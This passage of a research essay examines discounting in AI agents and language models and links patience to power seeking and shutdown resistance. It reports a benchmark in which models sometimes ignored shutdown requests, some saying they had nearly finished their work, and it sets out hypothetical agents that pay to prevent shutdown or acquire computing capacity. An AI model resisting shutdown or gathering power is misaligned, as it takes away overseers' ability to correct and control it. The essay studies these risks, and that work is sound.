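Moghimi and colleagues keep the separate sets of values but update the weights. At step t, they multiply each curve's weight by that curve's γᵗ and rescale the weights to add up to 1. Sozou's agent updates its beliefs by the same calculation. The weights on the impatient curves shrink fastest, and the agent's discounting closely approximates an anchored hyperbola, so it has no reason to change its plans.

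This agent's patience is limited because its one-step discount factor can never exceed its largest γ, which is below 1. Under exact hyperbolic discounting, the factor approaches 1 as the agent ages, and in endless tasks the agent's estimated values may never converge. For that case, Moghimi and colleagues propose capping the factor, which makes the discounting hyperbolic at first and exponential later. They introduced the cap for mathematical reasons, but it would also limit the growing patience that could make a frozen hyperbolic agent increasingly resistant to shutdown, although this use of the cap is an inference.

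In one test by Moghimi and colleagues, an agent invested money over 10 or 30 periods and could buy one goal halfway through and a more expensive one at the end. When the late goal was worth twice as much, a risk-neutral hyperbolic agent was more likely than an exponential one to buy the early goal. They call this a preference reversal. In Halevy's terms, the agent's preferences are not stationary but are consistent, because it always measures delays from the start.

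### Fifty Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues also trained agents on 50 Atari video games, with three runs of 40 million frames per game. The table compares their time-consistent agent with four others.

| Opponent | Games in which the time-consistent agent scored higher | Its median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic with fixed weights, as in Fedus and colleagues | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same, with the time step as an extra input | 33 | 8.0% |
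| Exponential, γ = 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |
| Ten exponential factors, acting only on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |

The time-consistent agent always has access to the step count, so the fairest opponent is the inconsistent agent that also has it. If the two were equally good, one of them would win at least 33 games about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably real.

Consistency may not explain this result, however, because the time-consistent agent also becomes more patient as a game goes on. With k = 0.05, the value used in these tests, the hyperbola's one-step discount factor rises from 0.95 at the start to 0.99 after 80 steps, while the inconsistent agent starts again from 0.95 at every step. Game scores normally count late points as much as early ones, so growing patience could raise an agent's score even if consistency itself did not help.

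The exponential agent was a weak baseline. It gave little weight to anything more than a few hundred steps away, learned only one set of values and had no information about the time step. The agent that learned ten sets of values and acted on the most patient one outperformed it in 30 games without using hyperbolic discounting.

These scores are weak evidence about long-term planning. A step lasts four frames, so 80 steps take about five seconds of play, and even a discount factor of 0.999 gives an effective horizon of only about a minute. The scores also use clipped rewards, so a reward of 1,000 points counts no more than a reward of 1, which removes most of the choices between a small reward now and a large one later. The agents also learn from experience which actions earn rewards, without working out a plan.

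### Money questions for language models

Researchers usually measure a language model's time preference by asking it about money. *Utility Engineering* (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months, then estimated the later amount that each model valued as much as the $1,000. GPT-4o's answers fit a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential curve poorly. The hyperbolic fit was better for larger models.

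The paper interprets this as a sign that larger models place considerable weight on the future. But the shape of a discount curve doesn't show how patient an agent is or whether it will drop its plans. The researchers also excluded models whose answers did not form a consistent curve.

Such disorder may be common. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a later one of about $25, $55 or $85. Discounting predicts that the later payment becomes more attractive as it gets larger or closer, but the choices of most models, including several that reason before answering, did not follow this pattern.

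Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices to estimate the discount rate (k) of language models. It was below 0.005 per day, a third to an eighth of the human figure of about 0.013. At these rates, a payment loses half its value after 77 days for people and after roughly 230 to 620 days for the models. Reasoning step by step before answering changed this patience, making a model with 4 billion parameters more present-biased and one with 8 billion more patient.

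Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models how much money in one year, and how much in ten, would be as attractive as $100 now. They used the answers to estimate the quasi-hyperbolic parameters β and δ. They report a δ above 1 for several models, as if those models valued money more the later it came.

The answers printed in the paper do not fit that result. Every model's median answer was at most $110 for one year and at least $150 for ten, which by the paper's own formula puts δ below 0.97. The models may simply have been calculating interest. The median model's answer for ten years was $259, which is what $100 becomes at 10% interest a year, and the highest, $310, corresponds to 12%. If so, the answers are weak evidence of how the models would trade off outcomes of their own.

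An incompetent model can also look patient. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a deadline and offered them $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. The small model Qwen3-4B still chose the larger sum about half the time, and the order of the options affected its choice far more than the amounts did. Only frontier models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

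### Patience that depends on the prompt

Small changes to a prompt can make the same model patient or impatient. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that encouraged a focus on the future with prompts that encouraged a focus on the present. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later options under the future-focused prompts.

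Assigning a model a character can have a much larger effect. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite a version of the marshmallow test, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for two. After each message that another minute had passed, the model chose to eat or wait. It waited until the end in about 76% of the 19,200 runs. The odds of eating in a given minute were 66 times as high when the prompt described a child as when it described an adult. When the prompt mentioned neither an age nor a liking for sweets, the model waited until the end in nearly every run.

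This test can't detect a hyperbolic change of plan. Eating always brings 1 at once, while the reward of 2 gets closer every minute, so an agent that waits at the first step should wait at every later one, whatever the shape of its discount curve. About half of the agents that ate did so at the first step. The rest must have eaten for a reason other than discounting, such as chance or the influence of other agents. Agents that could see what others were doing were more likely to eat.

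None of these studies repeated an offer after real time had passed, and none let a model pay to restrict its later choices. The marshmallow test only described the minutes of waiting in text, and Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok ran every trial in a new session without memory. For a model without memory, Monday and Tuesday differ only in the date given in the prompt. A proper test of preference reversals would need an agent that runs for days and keeps a record of its plans.

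### Different goals behind the same behavior

Even if researchers knew an agent's discount function exactly, they might not be able to infer its goals from its behavior. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts to infer an agent's rewards from its actions. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies what this method cannot recover about those rewards.

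Suppose a person with k = 1 stays at home instead of exercising. Exercise might take 16 units of effort today and bring her 30 units of benefit tomorrow, so that she values it at −16 + 15 = −1. Or it might take 1 unit of effort and bring no benefit, which is also worth −1 to her. She would stay at home in both cases. But if an assistant plans for her with an exponential factor of 0.9, exercise is worth 11 in the first case and −1 in the second, so the assistant can't tell from her behavior whether to recommend it.

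Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly all tasks with a limited number of steps, when the observed agent usually but not always chooses the better action. For any set of rewards in such a task, another set would produce identical behavior in the observed agent but a different best plan for an exponential agent. More data from the same task would not distinguish the two sets. The exception is when both agents give the next step the same weight relative to the present.

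By the same theorem, watching an exponential agent with δ = 0.5 would not reveal the best plan for one with δ = 0.9. A hyperbolic agent differs in that no exponential factor matches its discounting at every delay, so there is always some task in which the ambiguity remains.

An observer also has to know how the agent deals with its changing preferences. In Skalse and Abate's example, the person must first buy a gym membership for 1, a day before the exercise. On that day she values the whole plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. With the same rewards and discount curve, she could act in three different ways. If she is resolute, she sticks to the weights she started with, so she buys the membership and exercises. If she is naive, she buys it and then stays at home. If she is sophisticated, she never buys it.

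Similar doubts apply to an agent that never tries to gain power. It may have no use for more computing capacity, or it may value the capacity at 30 tomorrow but be unwilling to give up 16 for it today. If it later froze its weights and became more patient, it might start acquiring capacity, but only in the second case. Researchers could tell these cases apart by offering the capacity immediately, because an agent that valued it at 30 would then give up 16 for it and an agent with no use for it would not. Applying these doubts to power seeking is an inference.

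### Do capable systems tend towards long-term goals?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, argues that an agent will seek power only if it cares about a future distant enough for it to gain the power and use it. An agent that must finish a coding task in ten minutes may not have time to benefit from hacking into extra computers. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for agents with unlimited time horizons, because many useful tasks are short, though helping a company grow over five years would require a fairly long horizon. He adds that a long horizon could also arise by accident, for example if an agent learned to avoid harm, including harm in the distant future.

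Another of his conditions is that the agent is coherent enough to carry out its plans. A naive hyperbolic agent could fail this condition even if it cared a great deal about the distant future.

Developers want useful agents, so Thornley's point that impatient agents are less useful is a reason to expect longer horizons. Some AI safety researchers make the stronger claim that long-term goals tend to come with capability. They argue that an agent has to think about distant effects to cause large changes in the world, and that nobody knows how to train it to think about those effects without also making it care about them. Critics reply that intelligence and goals are largely independent, so a highly capable agent could in principle want as many paperclips as possible but always prefer one now to a hundred in a minute.

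The marshmallow results slightly favor the critics, because the same model acted patiently or impatiently depending on the character in its prompt. But a choice about an imaginary marshmallow is very different from a goal an agent pursues for months. Thornley's point requires fewer assumptions than the argument from capability, because it depends only on what developers want. It supports horizons about as long as the jobs developers want done, which fits Carlsmith's view.

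### An experiment that varies the discount curve

None of these studies varies the shape of an agent's discounting and measures whether the agent gathers resources or resists shutdown. *Utility Engineering* comes close because it also measured models' attitudes to power and to changes in their values. Larger models were less willing to accept such changes, but their liking for non-coercive power did not rise or fall with size. The study did not manipulate discounting, and so many other things change with a model's size that a correlation between discounting and these attitudes would reveal little about cause.

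Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) measured resistance to shutdown in *ShutdownMod* by inserting shutdown requests at ten points in recordings of software work and letting seven models respond. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. In one set, failures became more common towards the end of the recording, and some models explained that they had nearly finished. That would fit either an exponential or a hyperbolic agent, since both value a reward more as it gets closer. In another set, failures were less common near the end.

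A more direct experiment could use the earlier example of a shutdown on day 9. The agent can pay 4 that day to prevent the shutdown and earn 3 on each of the next two days. On day 0, it can also pay 0.05 for a lock that makes the later payment automatically. The table shows what each kind of agent should do. The hyperbolic agents have k = 1. On day 0, the exponential agent with δ = 0.68 gives days 0 to 11 the same total weight as the hyperbolic agents do.

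| Agent | Intends on day 0 to prevent shutdown | Buys the lock | Prevents shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.68 | No | No | No |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, naive | Yes | No | No |
| Hyperbolic, sophisticated | Yes, by using the lock | Yes | Yes |
| Hyperbolic, weights frozen on day 0 | Yes | No | Yes |

The patient exponential agent and the frozen hyperbolic one behave the same way here, so the researchers would have to test them at different ages to tell them apart. If preventing shutdown meant giving up 5.5 instead of 4, the exponential agent would accept shutdown on any day, but the frozen agent would accept it on day 9 and prevent it on day 99, because by then it would value the next two days' earnings at 5.91.

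To study resource gathering, the researchers could replace the shutdown with the six-step project and make the final reward extra computing capacity. If the naive time-inconsistent agent in the table kept planning to start the project but never did, this would support the view that such agents put off gaining power.

Researchers can build most of these agents with existing methods. Moghimi and colleagues' updated weights approximate the frozen agent, and Fedus and colleagues' fixed weights approximate the naive one. For the sophisticated agent, researchers could use methods that treat its present and future selves as players in a game.

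Researchers can already adjust a language model's patience to some extent. Rios-Sialer and colleagues changed Qwen3-4B's internal activity while it was running and more than tripled the odds that it would choose a long-term answer over a short-term one. Researchers could combine this method with Biyani and colleagues' shutdown requests to test whether greater patience makes a model more resistant to shutdown. This would not test whether the shape of the discount curve matters, because the method changes only how strongly a model favors the long term.
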